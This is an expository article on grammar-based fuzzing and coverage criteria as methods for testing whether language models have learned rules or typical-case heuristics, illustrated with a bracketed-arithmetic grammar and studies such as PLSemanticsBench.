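# Grammar-based fuzzing as a test of whether language models have learned rules or typical cases

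## What grammar-based fuzzing is and what it would show about a model

Grammar-based fuzzing tests software with inputs generated from a formal grammar, a finite set of rules that defines every valid string of a language. The program that generates the inputs is called a fuzzer. Because it works from the grammar rather than from examples of ordinary use, it produces many valid inputs that nobody would think of writing. Engineers have used the method for decades to find faults in web browsers and in compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions.

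More recently, researchers have applied grammar-based fuzzing to language models, neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing. These models can do sums or trace a computer program, though nobody programmed them to do either. A model that answers correctly may be following the rule that defines the task, or it may be using a heuristic, a shortcut that gives the right answer on common inputs and the wrong one on some valid inputs. Generated inputs can sometimes distinguish the two when a test made of common inputs cannot.

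### A small language and a shortcut

A language of bracketed sums is enough to show how this works. Its grammar is:

```
E → N | (E + E) | (E - E)
N → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives, and each alternative is a production, a rewriting step that the grammar allows. This grammar has thirteen productions, three for E and ten for N. Generation starts from E and replaces letters until none remain. To generate (5-(3-1)), a fuzzer rewrites E as (E - E), turns the left E into N and then into 5, rewrites the right E as (E - E) again, and fills in 3 and 1. The strings 5-3 and (5-3-1) are not in the language, because the grammar puts a separate pair of brackets around every operation.

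Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues (2018), in *Inputs from Hell*, give the general definition of a context-free grammar as four things: a set of symbols still to be rewritten (here E and N), a set of final symbols (the digits, signs and brackets), the productions, and a start symbol (E). "Context-free" means that the left side of a production is always a single symbol, so the production applies wherever that symbol stands. The record of which productions built a string, and in what nesting, is its derivation tree. In shortened form, with each minus sign marking one use of (E - E), two of the trees look like this:

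```
((5-3)-1)        (5-(3-1))

    -                -
   / \              / \
  -   1            5   -
 / \                  / \
5   3                3   1
```

The rule for evaluating these strings follows the tree. A digit has its own value, and a bracketed pair has the sum or difference of the values of its two parts. So ((5-3)-1) is 1 and (5-(3-1)) is 3.

A heuristic that ignores the brackets and works from left to right treats both strings as 5-3-1 and returns 1 for both, which is right for ((5-3)-1) but wrong for (5-(3-1)). It goes wrong only where a bracketed expression follows a minus sign, and even there a zero can make the answer correct, as in (5-(3-0)), which is 2 either way. The heuristic gets 6,200 of the 8,000 expressions with exactly three digits right, or 77.5 percent.

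That figure depends on treating all 8,000 as equally likely. The tester controls a fuzzer's probability settings, which determine how likely it is to produce each valid input, so one grammar allows many sampling distributions. Suppose a fuzzer nests to the left, as in ((5-3)-1), 99 percent of the time and chooses digits and signs evenly. The same heuristic would then score 99.55 percent, and about 64 percent of hundred-question tests would show no errors.

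In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small networks on nearly this language, with whole numbers from -10 to 10 in place of digits. They describe two procedures that always give the correct answer. One finishes each bracket before combining it with what came earlier. The other works from left to right, adding or subtracting each number as it arrives and keeping a stack of signs to track which brackets are under a minus. A network could therefore follow the rule by computing it in more than one way.

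Most of their gated recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, could process expressions longer than any in training, with an error that grew slowly. The best of them did much worse on nine-number expressions nested entirely to the right than on those nested entirely to the left. The bracket-blind heuristic also fails on right-nested expressions, but that is not enough to conclude that the network used it. Measurements of the network's internal state matched the running-total procedure closely overall (a correlation of 0.95 on nine-number expressions) but poorly on right-nested expressions. The researchers left the reason open.

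### From parsers to compilers

The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars* traces the use of grammars to generate test inputs to work by Burkhardt in 1967. Purdom (1972), in *A sentence generator for testing parsers*, gave a fast algorithm that produces a small set of short sentences that together use every production of a grammar at least once. He meant them for testing parsers, which recover the structure of a string from its text, and for catching mistakes in the grammar itself. Compilers later became the main target. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, which generates random C programs, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others wrongly without warning. One widely distributed compiler turned a function that checks whether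 1 is greater than 255 into code that returns true. Yang and colleagues attribute part of their success to "atypical combinations" of language features, which are too rare in compiler developers' fixed test collections.

### What follows when only the distribution changes

A compiler that passes its standard tests but fails on odd, valid programs resembles a model that has learned typical cases. Fuzzing can test models too because the rule for evaluating an expression is the same for every valid input, whichever fuzzer produced it. A model that follows the rule should not start failing when only the sampling distribution changes. If it does, it was relying on something that held under the old distribution but not under the new one.

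Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) state this inference and the conditions that support it in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They used small logic puzzles in template English, each made up of some facts about a person called Alice, some if-then statements, and a question about whether a further fact follows. They wrote two generators, each able to produce every puzzle in the space, and trained BERT, an early language model, on puzzles from one of them. On puzzles that needed six steps of reasoning, BERT scored 95.5 percent when the test came from the same generator and 57.3 percent when it came from the other. The researchers also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every puzzle, which rules out lack of capacity as the explanation. They attribute the drop to statistical cues BERT had learned, such as the number of if-then statements in a puzzle, since any given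 conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more statements.

The new distribution has to stay within the same size limits, because a model may fail on a 200-digit expression for reasons unrelated to brackets. Failure within those limits suggests that the model hasn't learned the rules, but success doesn't prove that it has, because a heuristic may happen to cover both distributions. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on both generators together, it did well on both, but its accuracy fell again on a slightly altered third generator.

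### Rules from training and rules from the prompt

Saying that a model "follows rules" can mean that it learned a rule in training, as when it evaluates (5-(3-1)) with no explanation of the minus sign, or that it follows a rule written into its prompt, the text given to it at the time of use. Discussions often merge the two, but a model could do well at either and badly at the other.

A model that has learned rules is easiest to tell apart from one that has learned typical cases when the supplied rule contradicts the one it absorbed in training. For example, a model could be told that + now subtracts and - now adds, then asked to evaluate (5+(3+1)). The supplied rule gives 5-(3-1), which is 3. The usual meaning of the sign gives 9. A model that accepts the new meanings but ignores the brackets gets 5-3-1, which is 1.

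Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ran this kind of test on whole programs. The prompt contained a formal semantics, a mathematical statement of what each construct of the language does when executed, and the model had to work out the variables' final values. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, got 75 percent of the human-written programs right under the normal meanings when it reasoned step by step. It got 3 percent when familiar operators exchanged meanings (an operator swap) and 56 percent when unfamiliar characters replaced the operators but the meanings stayed the same (a symbol replacement). Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored 100, 97 and 94 percent in the same three conditions. Llama's difficulty, then, was largely in overriding the operators' familiar meanings. With unfamiliar symbols it could often use the definitions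 it was given, and a test consisting only of swaps would have understated that ability.

Many experiments involve both kinds of rule. In the logic puzzles, the text gives the if-then statements, but the model must have learned during training how to chain them. A model that fails could in principle be mishandling either the statements or the chaining.

### Why passing can never be proof

Any finite set of questions and answers fits many different rules, which agree on those questions but differ on others. For example, a procedure that respects brackets two levels deep and ignores any deeper ones gets every three-digit expression right. In *Structured programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that software has too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness, and that testing can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none.

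The limiting case is a lookup table, a program that stores each test question beside its answer. A large enough table passes any finite test. The philosopher Ned Block went further in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, arguing that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour and still process information differently. Stuart Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), calls the worry about memorised answers the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour. He rejects it in a paper that concludes that no machine could pass the Turing test (a comparison of a computer's conversation with a person's) by memorising.

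In the bracket language, an expression with n digits can take C(n-1) × 2^(n-1) × 10^n forms, where C(n-1), a Catalan number, is the number of ways to nest the brackets. For three digits this gives the 8,000 above. For ten digits it gives about 2.5 × 10^16, and for twenty about 9 × 10^34, far more than any model could store. A tester who draws twenty-digit expressions at random can therefore disregard the possibility of a lookup table. This doesn't refute Block's claim, which is about what goes on inside a system. Rule competence is only about behaviour, and a system has it if it follows the defining rule on all valid inputs within stated limits of size, however rare they are.

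Short wrong procedures are a more practical worry than huge tables. The left-to-right heuristic takes almost no storage and can be applied to expressions of any length. Statistical testing gives only partial protection against such procedures. If a thousand inputs drawn independently from one distribution all pass, a failure rate above about 0.3 percent under that distribution is hard to believe (at 95 percent confidence, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests). The thousand passes are very little evidence about any other distribution, and a fuzzer that nested only to the left could run for a year without catching the heuristic.

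The same problem exists in principle when testing people, yet a short exam often settles whether a student has understood something. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so an examiner can choose questions that expose all of them. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone. If someone interprets the concept in one of the ways people actually do, and answers every question in the set correctly, their interpretation must be correct. If the left-to-right mistake were the only one people ever made with brackets, (5-(3-1)) would be a keystone by itself. But models may make mistakes that people don't, so a keystone for people may not be enough to test a model.

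Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, the models still failed about 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. These rates come from older models and concepts such as slant rhyme, so we can't infer from them how often models fail at arithmetic. The reasoning still applies to arithmetic, and it favours random generation because the tester doesn't have to guess in advance what mistakes a model might make.

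### What a failure can support

One wrong answer to a valid input is enough to refute the claim that a model's behaviour follows the rule everywhere within the stated limits. To explain why the model failed, it helps to distinguish performance from competence, as cognitive scientists have done since the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply this distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who cheats can perform well without competence, while a student who knows the material may panic and perform badly.

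Test conditions can lower a model's score. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across embedded clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people were tested on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists other conditions that can lower a score, such as the format of the prompt, constraints on the output, and tokenization, which is how a model's software splits text into pieces.

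A model's wrong answers can narrow down the explanations for its failures more than its score can. Suppose a model misses 200 expressions in which a bracket follows a minus sign. If nearly all of its answers equal the left-to-right value, such as 1 for both (5-(3-1)) and (9-(6-2)), then a left-to-right heuristic is the best explanation because it predicts the specific errors. If the answers scatter, the model is at least as likely to have slipped in applying a rule it knows, and more failures of the same kind will not show which explanation is right.

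## Generating inputs that are valid but unusual

A tester can write a fuzzer's probability settings into the grammar itself by attaching a probability to every production. The result is a probabilistic grammar. For the bracket language, one possible setting is:

```
E → 90% N | 5% (E + E) | 5% (E - E)
N → 10% for each digit from 0 to 9
```

The fuzzer replaces letters as before, but now draws each production according to these percentages. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of the productions used to make it. To produce (5-(3-1)), the fuzzer has to draw (E - E) twice, N three times and three particular digits, so the probability is 0.05² × 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 1.8 in a million. Bettscheider (2025) points out in *Input Grammars in Practice* that the order in which the fuzzer replaces the letters makes no difference, because the grammar is context-free.

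For the same reason, these probabilities cannot favour one nesting shape over another. The expression ((5-3)-1) uses the same productions as (5-(3-1)), so the two are equally likely whatever the percentages. To nest to the left 99 percent of the time, a fuzzer needs a different grammar for the same language, such as one with separate symbols for left and right operands, each with its own percentages.

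### How the probabilities set the size

Let p be the probability that E becomes N, and let the two compound productions, (E + E) and (E - E), share the rest equally. Write m for the expected number of E's in a derivation tree. The first E counts as one, and with probability 1-p it brings in two more, each of which heads a tree with m E's on average. So m = 1 + 2(1-p)m, which gives

m = 1/(2p-1), for p above 1/2.

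At p = 0.9 the average tree has 1.25 E's, and at p = 0.6 it has 5.

The heuristic that ignores brackets can only go wrong when the right operand of a subtraction is itself compound. A fraction (1-p)/2 of the E's become subtractions, and each has a compound right operand with probability 1-p. The expected number of these subtractions per expression is therefore (1-p)²/(2(2p-1)), which is about 0.006 at p = 0.9 and 0.4 at p = 0.6. They tend to cluster in long expressions, so only 15.6 percent of expressions contain at least one at p = 0.6, and 0.6 percent do at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, more than half of all hundred-question tests would contain no expression that could expose the heuristic, while a typical test at p = 0.6 would contain about fifteen.

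Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 only makes the expressions longer, not stranger. Any two expressions with the same number of digits use N the same number of times, and likewise the compound productions, so they are equally likely at any p. At p = 0.9, the heuristic looks nearly perfect because nine expressions in ten are a single digit. A model that scores lower at p = 0.6 than at p = 0.9 might be ignoring brackets, or it might just be worse at long expressions.

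Short test inputs have inflated the scores of other methods too. Bettscheider re-examined five published methods for inferring a program's input grammar. Their developers had scored them on a fixed number of generated inputs, with a bias towards short ones. When the test inputs covered each grammar systematically, the scores could fall considerably.

Lowering p gives longer expressions, but if p is below 1/2, the fuzzer may never finish, because each E produces more than one new E on average. It finishes with probability p/(1-p). The most obvious setting makes the three productions for E equally likely, so p = 1/3 and half of all attempts would run forever. Bettscheider explains that fuzzers usually avoid this by favouring productions with less recursion once the tree reaches a certain depth. In the bracket language, that means turning every remaining E into a digit.

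With such a cut-off, the order of replacement affects the shape of the expressions. Suppose the fuzzer always replaces the leftmost letter and stops growing the expression after fifty replacements. Nearly all the remaining E's are right operands, and each becomes a single digit. The longest expressions in the test are then nested mostly on the left, which is the shape that the bracket-blind heuristic handles correctly. Picking the next letter at random avoids this.

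### Learning what is common and inverting it

A tester who wants unusual inputs first needs a description of the usual ones. Pavese and colleagues parse a sample of ordinary inputs and count how often each production occurs. Dividing each count by the total for the same left-hand symbol gives a probabilistic grammar that produces more inputs like the sample. They replace each count w with 1/w to produce inputs unlike the sample, then rescale so that the probabilities of each symbol's alternatives again add up to 1.

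Pavese and colleagues give the example of the expression 1*(2+3). The digits 1, 2 and 3 occur once each, so each gets a learned probability of one third and the other seven digits get zero. Inversion gives the unseen digits a weight of 1/0, which Pavese and colleagues treat as infinite. The seven unseen digits then get a probability of 14.3 percent each, and 1, 2 and 3 never appear in the generated inputs.

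The same procedure works poorly for (5-(3-1)). In this expression, E becomes N three times, (E - E) twice and (E + E) never. After inversion, E always becomes (E + E). The fuzzer then never produces a minus sign, so the bracket-blind heuristic would get everything right. The fuzzer also never finishes an expression, because E never becomes N.

A larger sample that includes both signs solves the first problem but not the second. Every finished expression has one more digit than it has signs, so N is always the most common production for E in a sample, and inversion makes it the rarest. For any sample in this language, the inverted probability of N is below 20 percent, and fewer than a quarter of attempts would finish without a limit on expansions. Pavese and colleagues therefore set a limit, after which they always take the shortest way to complete the input. They acknowledge that this biases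 the output and that the effects are hard to determine.

They tried the method on eleven Java programs, nine of which read the data format JSON, one JavaScript and one CSS, the language for styling web pages. For each format they learned probabilities from five files picked at random from the code-sharing site GitHub. They then generated 100,000 files with the learned probabilities and 100,000 with the inverted ones, and recorded how often each method (a named unit of a program's code) ran. With the learned probabilities, the JSON programs behaved much as they did on the original files. The inverted probabilities reached between 6 and 25 methods per program that the original files had never reached. They also produced one-line JavaScript programs that crashed Rhino, a widely used JavaScript engine, such as:

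```
var { a: {} = 'b' } = {};
```

This line unpacks a structure into several variables at once, a feature that few people's code contains. For CSS, inversion changed almost nothing because the learned probabilities were already nearly equal, and inverting a uniform distribution leaves it unchanged.

### Searching with feedback

Inversion favors whatever the sample lacks, whether or not it makes the program fail. In the journal version of their work, Pavese and colleagues also learn from inputs that have already caused a failure, to generate more like them. *Evolutionary Grammar-Based Fuzzing* (Eberlein, Noller and colleagues, 2020) extends this into a loop. The tool generates a batch of inputs, runs the program on them, and keeps those that trigger an exception (an error that interrupts the program) or have a complex structure for their length. It learns new production probabilities from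 the inputs it kept, then randomly alters some of those probabilities before the next round, which can bring back productions whose probability had fallen to zero. On ten programs, the loop triggered 11 types of exception, compared with 6 for the original method.

*Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (Kirschner and Soremekun, 2025) presents FDLoop, which lets the tester choose what to look for: exceptions, long running times, code that no test has reached yet, or new pairings of input features with the code they trigger. The paper's example is a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and crashes when the second number is 0. None of the eight starting inputs has 0 as its second number. In one round, the fuzzer generates the pair (21, 4), a random change to one bit turns the 4 into a 0, and the program crashes. FDLoop keeps that input and learns from it, so zeros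 become more common in the next round.

In a comparison on ten programs, FDLoop triggered 14 distinct exceptions when set to search for them. A fuzzer with learned probabilities triggered 9, one with equal probabilities triggered 3, and one with inverted probabilities triggered 2. The inverted fuzzer caused 480 exceptions in total, more than the learned one, but most were repeats of the same two. How much inputs differ from the sample is therefore a poor guide to how varied the exceptions they trigger will be. The 500 real files used as the starting sample triggered 15 distinct exceptions, one more than FDLoop, although they contained about a hundred times as much text.

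When testing a language model, the search can look for wrong answers instead of exceptions. This should find a model's weak points faster than blind generation, but the resulting failure rate is a poor measure of how often the model fails in general, because the search keeps only inputs that fail. Comparing two models on inputs found by attacking one of them would also be unfair to that one. A tester who wants a failure rate can use the search to form a hypothesis, such as "fails when a bracket follows a minus", and then measure the rate on fresh inputs generated without feedback.

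### Constraints that a grammar cannot express

On some measures, FDLoop did worse than real JavaScript and CSS files. Kirschner and Soremekun attribute this to constraints that their grammars leave out, such as the requirement to define a variable before using it. A context-free production replaces a symbol without regard to the rest of the string, so it can't ensure that a variable name matches one declared earlier. If a language had only ten possible variable names, a grammar could enforce this rule with a separate copy of each symbol for each of the 1,024 possible sets of declared names. No context-free grammar can enforce it if the number of possible names is unlimited.

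The simplest way to get valid inputs is to generate freely and discard whatever breaks a constraint. This preserves the relative probabilities of the valid inputs, but it becomes impractical as programs grow. If a program uses variables in twenty places, and each time the fuzzer has an even chance of picking a declared name, only about one program in a million is valid.

A legality mask prevents the mistake instead. At each step, the fuzzer sets the probability of every illegal choice to zero and rescales the others. To identify the illegal choices, it has to keep track of context, such as which variables have been declared and whether it is inside a loop. Rescaling changes the distribution, so the percentages in a fuzzer's output don't exactly match those in its settings.

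Writing masks by hand for every new constraint is laborious. With more general tools, the tester only has to state the constraint. ISLa, developed by Dominic Steinhöfel and Andreas Zeller, expresses constraints as logical formulas about the derivation tree and uses a solver to satisfy them. The newer Fandango, as Bettscheider describes it, takes a grammar and constraints written in Python. These can cover variable definitions or a checksum, a number that has to agree with the rest of the file. Fandango starts with inputs that satisfy the grammar and evolves them until they also satisfy the constraints. Bettscheider extended it so that the tester can also set goals for the program's execution, and got better results from combining the two kinds of requirement than from using either alone. The probability that such a search will produce a given input is unknown, so it is poorly suited to estimating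 how often something fails.

People who test parsers sometimes want invalid inputs too. Bendrissou, Cadar and Donaldson (2024), in *Grammar Mutation for Testing Input Parsers*, altered grammars to produce slightly malformed files and found faults that no valid file could have triggered. But in a test of whether a model has learned rules, an input that the rules don't cover has no right answer, so the model's response can't show whether it follows them.

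### A fuzzer for small C-like programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues combined these parts in PLSemanticsBench, the benchmark they built for their experiments on swapped and replaced operators. Its programs are written in C*, a simplified version of the programming language C with whole-number variables, assignments, if-else statements and while loops.

The fuzzer first picks five to ten variables, declares them, and initializes each with a random arithmetic expression. It then fills the program with blocks of one to three statements. Each statement is an assignment with probability 0.4, a while loop with probability 0.3, an if-else with probability 0.2, and a break (which leaves the current loop) with probability 0.09. Continue, which skips to the loop's next iteration, and halt, which ends the program, each have probability 0.005. Legality masks keep the program valid by removing choices that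 would be errors. For example, they remove break and continue outside a loop, which raises the probability of an assignment there from 0.40 to 0.44.

These probabilities would cause the same runaway growth as in the bracket language. A while loop contains one new block and an if-else contains two, so a statement adds 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7 new blocks on average. If blocks of one, two and three statements are equally common, a block contains 1.4 new blocks on average, so each level of nesting has 40 percent more blocks than the one above it. Thimmaiah and colleagues allow this growth down to a depth of five. Below that, they reduce the probability of new loops and conditionals along a cosine curve, which falls gently at first and then more steeply, and they set a maximum depth of ten. This limits growth more gradually than replacing every open branch with its shortest completion at once.

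A valid program can also loop forever. To guard against this, the fuzzer gives each loop its own counter, which steadily rises or falls, and adds a limit on it to the loop's condition. The counter changes near the end of the loop's body, so a continue statement could still skip the change. Thimmaiah and colleagues describe normal termination as highly probable, and their prompt allows a model to answer that a program never ends or contains an error.

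The benchmark also includes programs that people wrote and programs that a language model translated from C++. The medians show how far the fuzzer's programs are from both:

| Median per program | Human-written | Model-translated | Fuzzer-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 19 | 106 | 794 |
| Cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of decision points) | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| Deepest nesting of loops in the text | 1 | 1 | 6 |
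| Deepest nesting of loops reached when run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps in the execution | 20 | 180 | 190 |

The fuzzed programs look unusual, but they run for about as many steps as the translated ones, and the median fuzzed program never enters a nested loop. Much of the strange code is in branches that never run. A model still has to process all of it to find the parts that matter, so a wrong answer may come from failing to track the relevant code across 794 lines rather than from misapplying the rule for nested loops.

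### Fixing the size before the shape

Making every valid input up to a size limit equally likely seems neutral, but almost all the inputs it produces are at the limit. The bracket language has 10 expressions with one digit, 200 with two, 8,000 with three, 400,000 with four and 22.4 million with five. With a limit of five digits, 98.2 percent of the test inputs will have five. Raising the limit doesn't help, because each extra digit multiplies the number of expressions by a factor that approaches 80. The same happens in most formal languages, because each added symbol multiplies the possibilities.

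To fix this, the fuzzer can choose the size first and then sample uniformly among the inputs of that size. For example, an expression with five digits can be nested in 14 ways, of which 5 put one digit to the left of the main sign, 2 put two, 2 put three and 5 put four. The fuzzer therefore chooses among these splits in the proportions 5:2:2:5. It splits each part in the same way, then chooses the signs and digits uniformly.

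Sampling like this catches the bracket-blind heuristic quickly, because a compound expression follows a minus somewhere in 25 percent of three-digit expressions, 60 percent of five-digit ones and 92 percent of ten-digit ones. It also lets a tester compare a model's scores on two sets of ten-digit expressions, one nested entirely to the left and one sampled uniformly. A difference between those scores cannot come from the number of digits.

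### Measuring how unusual an input is

An input is atypical if it is improbable under some reference distribution. The natural reference for a language model is its training data, but few developers publish it, so testers have to use substitutes.

The first substitute is the probability of the input under a grammar learned from a sample, as in the method of Pavese and colleagues. Computing it requires no access to the model, but the probability falls with every production used, so it is only useful for comparing inputs of similar size. It also ignores how productions are arranged, so (5-(3-1)) and ((5-3)-1) always get the same probability, even if every expression in the sample nests to the left. Pavese and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a plus sign that is common in general but rare inside brackets, which their probabilities would miss.

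Corpus statistics, such as the line counts and nesting depths in the table above, can capture how the parts of an input are arranged only if the tester chooses to measure it. The two expressions differ in how often a bracket follows a minus sign, for example, but a tester who counts only depth will miss this. The choice of statistics therefore depends on a guess about what is difficult for the model, which random generation was supposed to make unnecessary.

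The model's own perplexity needs no such guess. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and perplexity measures how low those probabilities are on average. For a text of n tokens it is

exp(-(1/n) × the sum of log P(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity comes closest to measuring what is unusual for this particular model, but it depends on surface details as well as structure. Random variable names raise it without making a program any harder to execute. A long fuzzed program may have low perplexity because, after a few hundred lines of similar statements, the next one is easy to predict. Many commercial services also don't report the probabilities needed to calculate it.

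These measures diverge in the two altered conditions of PLSemanticsBench. For the symbol replacement, Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the operators and keywords in letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which will be rare in a model's training data. The derivation tree keeps its shape, so a grammar-based measure that treats the new symbols as equivalent to the old ones gives the program the same score as before. But the text changes a great deal. The median fuzzed program goes from 9,183 tokens to 19,016 in the count for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and perplexity would probably change too.

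The operator swap changes only the supplied meanings and leaves the program text identical, so any measure applied to the program alone gives the same value before and after. Yet Llama 3.3 70B's score collapsed in this condition. The combination of an ordinary program with an unfamiliar rule was unusual. No setting of the fuzzer's probabilities will produce that combination, so a tester has to vary it deliberately.

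## Measuring which rules and combinations the tests have reached

A test set can contain many unusual inputs and still lack the one combination that would expose a shortcut. Testers look for such gaps with a coverage criterion, a list of features the test set must exercise. The test set's coverage is the share of those features it has exercised so far.

### Productions, places and chains

Production coverage, the goal of Purdom's sentence generator, counts the productions that the tests use at least once. The expression (5-(3-1)) uses five of the bracket language's thirteen: E → N, E → (E - E), and the ones for 5, 3 and 1. These five expressions use all thirteen:

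```
(0+1)   (2-3)   (4+5)   (6-7)   (8+9)
```

None of them has a bracket inside a bracket, so the left-to-right heuristic gets every one right. Adding nested expressions may not expose the heuristic. The expression (((((((((0+1)-2)+3)-4)+5)-6)+7)-8)+9) alone uses every production, but it equals 5 with or without its brackets because no compound expression stands to the right of a minus sign.

Context-dependent coverage also depends on where each production is used. Fischer, Lämmel and Zaytsev, in *Comparison of Context-free Grammars Based on Parsing Generated Test Data*, define one form, unfolding coverage, which requires the tests to use every production at every place where its left-hand symbol appears on the right side of a production. In the bracket language, E appears in four places, as the left and right operands of plus and minus, and each place allows three productions. N appears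 in one place and has ten productions, so there are 4 × 3 + 10 = 22 requirements. The five short expressions meet 14 of them. The other eight each require a compound expression as an operand, and in two of them that operand is to the right of a minus.

The third criterion has an adjustable depth. Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller, in *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage*, define a k-path as a chain of k grammar elements, each directly inside the one before it in the derivation tree. The elements are the symbols as they stand in the productions, including brackets and signs. Separate occurrences count separately, so the left operand of a minus is a different element from the right operand. For a given k,

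k-path coverage = (distinct k-paths in the tests) / (distinct k-paths that the grammar allows).

Applied to the bracket language, the criteria give these counts:

| Criterion | Features to reach | Reached by (5-(3-1)) | Reached by the five short expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production coverage | 13 | 5 | 13 |
| Context-dependent coverage | 22 | 6 | 14 |
| k-paths, k = 1 | 22 | 10 | 22 |
| k-paths, k = 2 | 65 | 15 | 24 |
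| k-paths, k = 3 | 270 | 11 | 14 |

At k = 1, (5-(3-1)) and ((5-3)-1) contain the same elements. At k = 2, each contains 15 chains, ten of which appear in both. One chain found only in (5-(3-1)) leads from the right operand of a minus to another minus sign.

From k = 3 on, the number of chains quadruples with each step, reaching 4,320 at k = 5. That is still manageable compared with the number of complete expressions, which grows from 210 with at most one level of brackets to 88,210 with two and 15.6 billion with three. Lämmel and Schulte describe the same rapid growth and conclude that testing every combination is hopeless for a realistic grammar. A generator also needs fewer inputs than there are chains, because each input contains many chains. Havrikov and colleagues' generator needed 201 inputs on average to cover JSON at k = 5, but 11,409 for Markdown, a notation for formatting text.

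### Full coverage with the wrong digits

A test can include the right structures without their affecting the answer. *Grammar-Based Testing for Little Languages* (van Heerden, Raselimo and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator that builds the feature it needs and completes the rest of the program as briefly as possible, naming every variable `a`. In the bracket language all digits are equally short, so a similar generator might always choose 0. It would then put a subtraction to the right of a minus by writing (0-(0-0)), which equals 0 even if the model ignores the brackets.

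With zeros as filler, a test set can contain all 270 chains at k = 3 while the heuristic gets every answer right. At k = 4, a chain can run from the right operand of a minus, through the right operand of the subtraction inside it, down to a particular digit. The shortest expression with such a chain ending in 7 is (0-(0-7)), which equals 7, but the heuristic gives -7. Random filler digits would usually reveal the heuristic's error much earlier, since it gets (a-(b-c)) wrong whenever c isn't zero.

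When van Heerden and colleagues tested compilers with random names and numbers instead of the shortest ones, the tests ran about the same share of the compilers' code. The random versions triggered slightly fewer kinds of error message, because random names rarely clashed. The choice of values matters more when a test checks what an expression evaluates to.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

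In ordinary software, tests that use every rule of a grammar can still miss most of the faults that a larger set catches. Hennessy and Power (2005), in *An Analysis of Rule Coverage as a Criterion*, reduced one collection of C++ test programs from 5,067 to 26 and another from 440 to 22, while still using all 479 productions of the C++ grammar in each. They then planted faults in three tools that read C++ code. The reduced tests missed 59 percent of the faults that the full tests caught in one tool, 96.5 percent in another, and all of them in the third. Part of the loss may simply come from running so few tests, and a comparison with 26 programs picked at random would have shown how much.

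Covering longer chains of grammar rules exposed more faults in one study, in which Van Heerden and colleagues tested 61 compilers written by second-year students. A set of 37 programs that covered every grammar symbol revealed wrongly reported syntax errors in 8 compilers and crashes in 39. A set of 427 programs that covered every chain of four derivation steps revealed wrongly reported errors in 19 compilers and crashes in 43. But about 73 random programs, with slightly less text in total, revealed wrongly reported errors in 21 compilers and crashes in 47, on average. The random programs were nearly five times as long, which gave each one more chances to combine features.

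Havrikov and colleagues got the opposite result: at k = 3, their generator's inputs ran more of the code than randomly generated ones in 23 of 24 programs. However, they matched the two generators by number of inputs, while van Heerden and colleagues matched them by total length, which may explain some of the disagreement. The results from the student compilers also support using a mixture, since random tests, systematic tests and deliberately invalid programs together found errors in every compiler. Someone testing a language model could likewise generate inputs at random, measure the coverage, and add inputs for whatever is missing.

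Depth also matters when a program has learned the language from examples. Bettscheider (ICSE 2026) re-examined grammar miners, which are tools that infer a grammar for a program's inputs. These tools are not language models, but the problem is similar, since an inferred grammar can get each element right and still mishandle combinations. One miner, Arvada, works from sample inputs and from checks of whether the program that reads them accepts other strings as valid. *Learning Highly Recursive Input Grammars* (2021), which introduced Arvada, measured its precision as the share of valid strings among 1,000 sampled from each inferred grammar.

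For Tiny-C, a very small relative of C, the original precision figure was 73 percent. Bettscheider built inputs around k-paths and found 75 percent at k = 1 but 46 percent at k = 5. Arvada's grammars for simple arithmetic and for the document format XML, however, had perfect precision at every depth.

Some of the Tiny-C drop could come from length alone, since a longer input has more places to go wrong. For another miner, Treevada, Bettscheider this time looked at valid strings that the inferred grammar wrongly rejected, and counted only the faults that no shorter chain could explain. There were five across seven languages. One was in the Tiny-C grammar, which accepted a bracketed comparison after "if" or "while" but rejected it as a statement by itself. So some faults appear only in combination, but most of the longer failing chains contained a simpler fault.

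Bettscheider also shows that precision scores can be badly misleading when nobody checks the sampler's coverage. One deliberately awkward grammar accepts any non-empty string, yet scores perfect precision as a grammar for JSON. The usual samplers stop expanding at a fixed depth, before they reach the production for arbitrary text. A million samples from each miner's own sampler contained only digits, and a number is valid JSON.

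### Counting the rules that apply during execution

All the criteria so far measure only the text of an input. But deeply nested code may never run, as the fuzzed programs of PLSemanticsBench showed. A test set could therefore reach every nesting in the grammar while rarely requiring a model to execute one.

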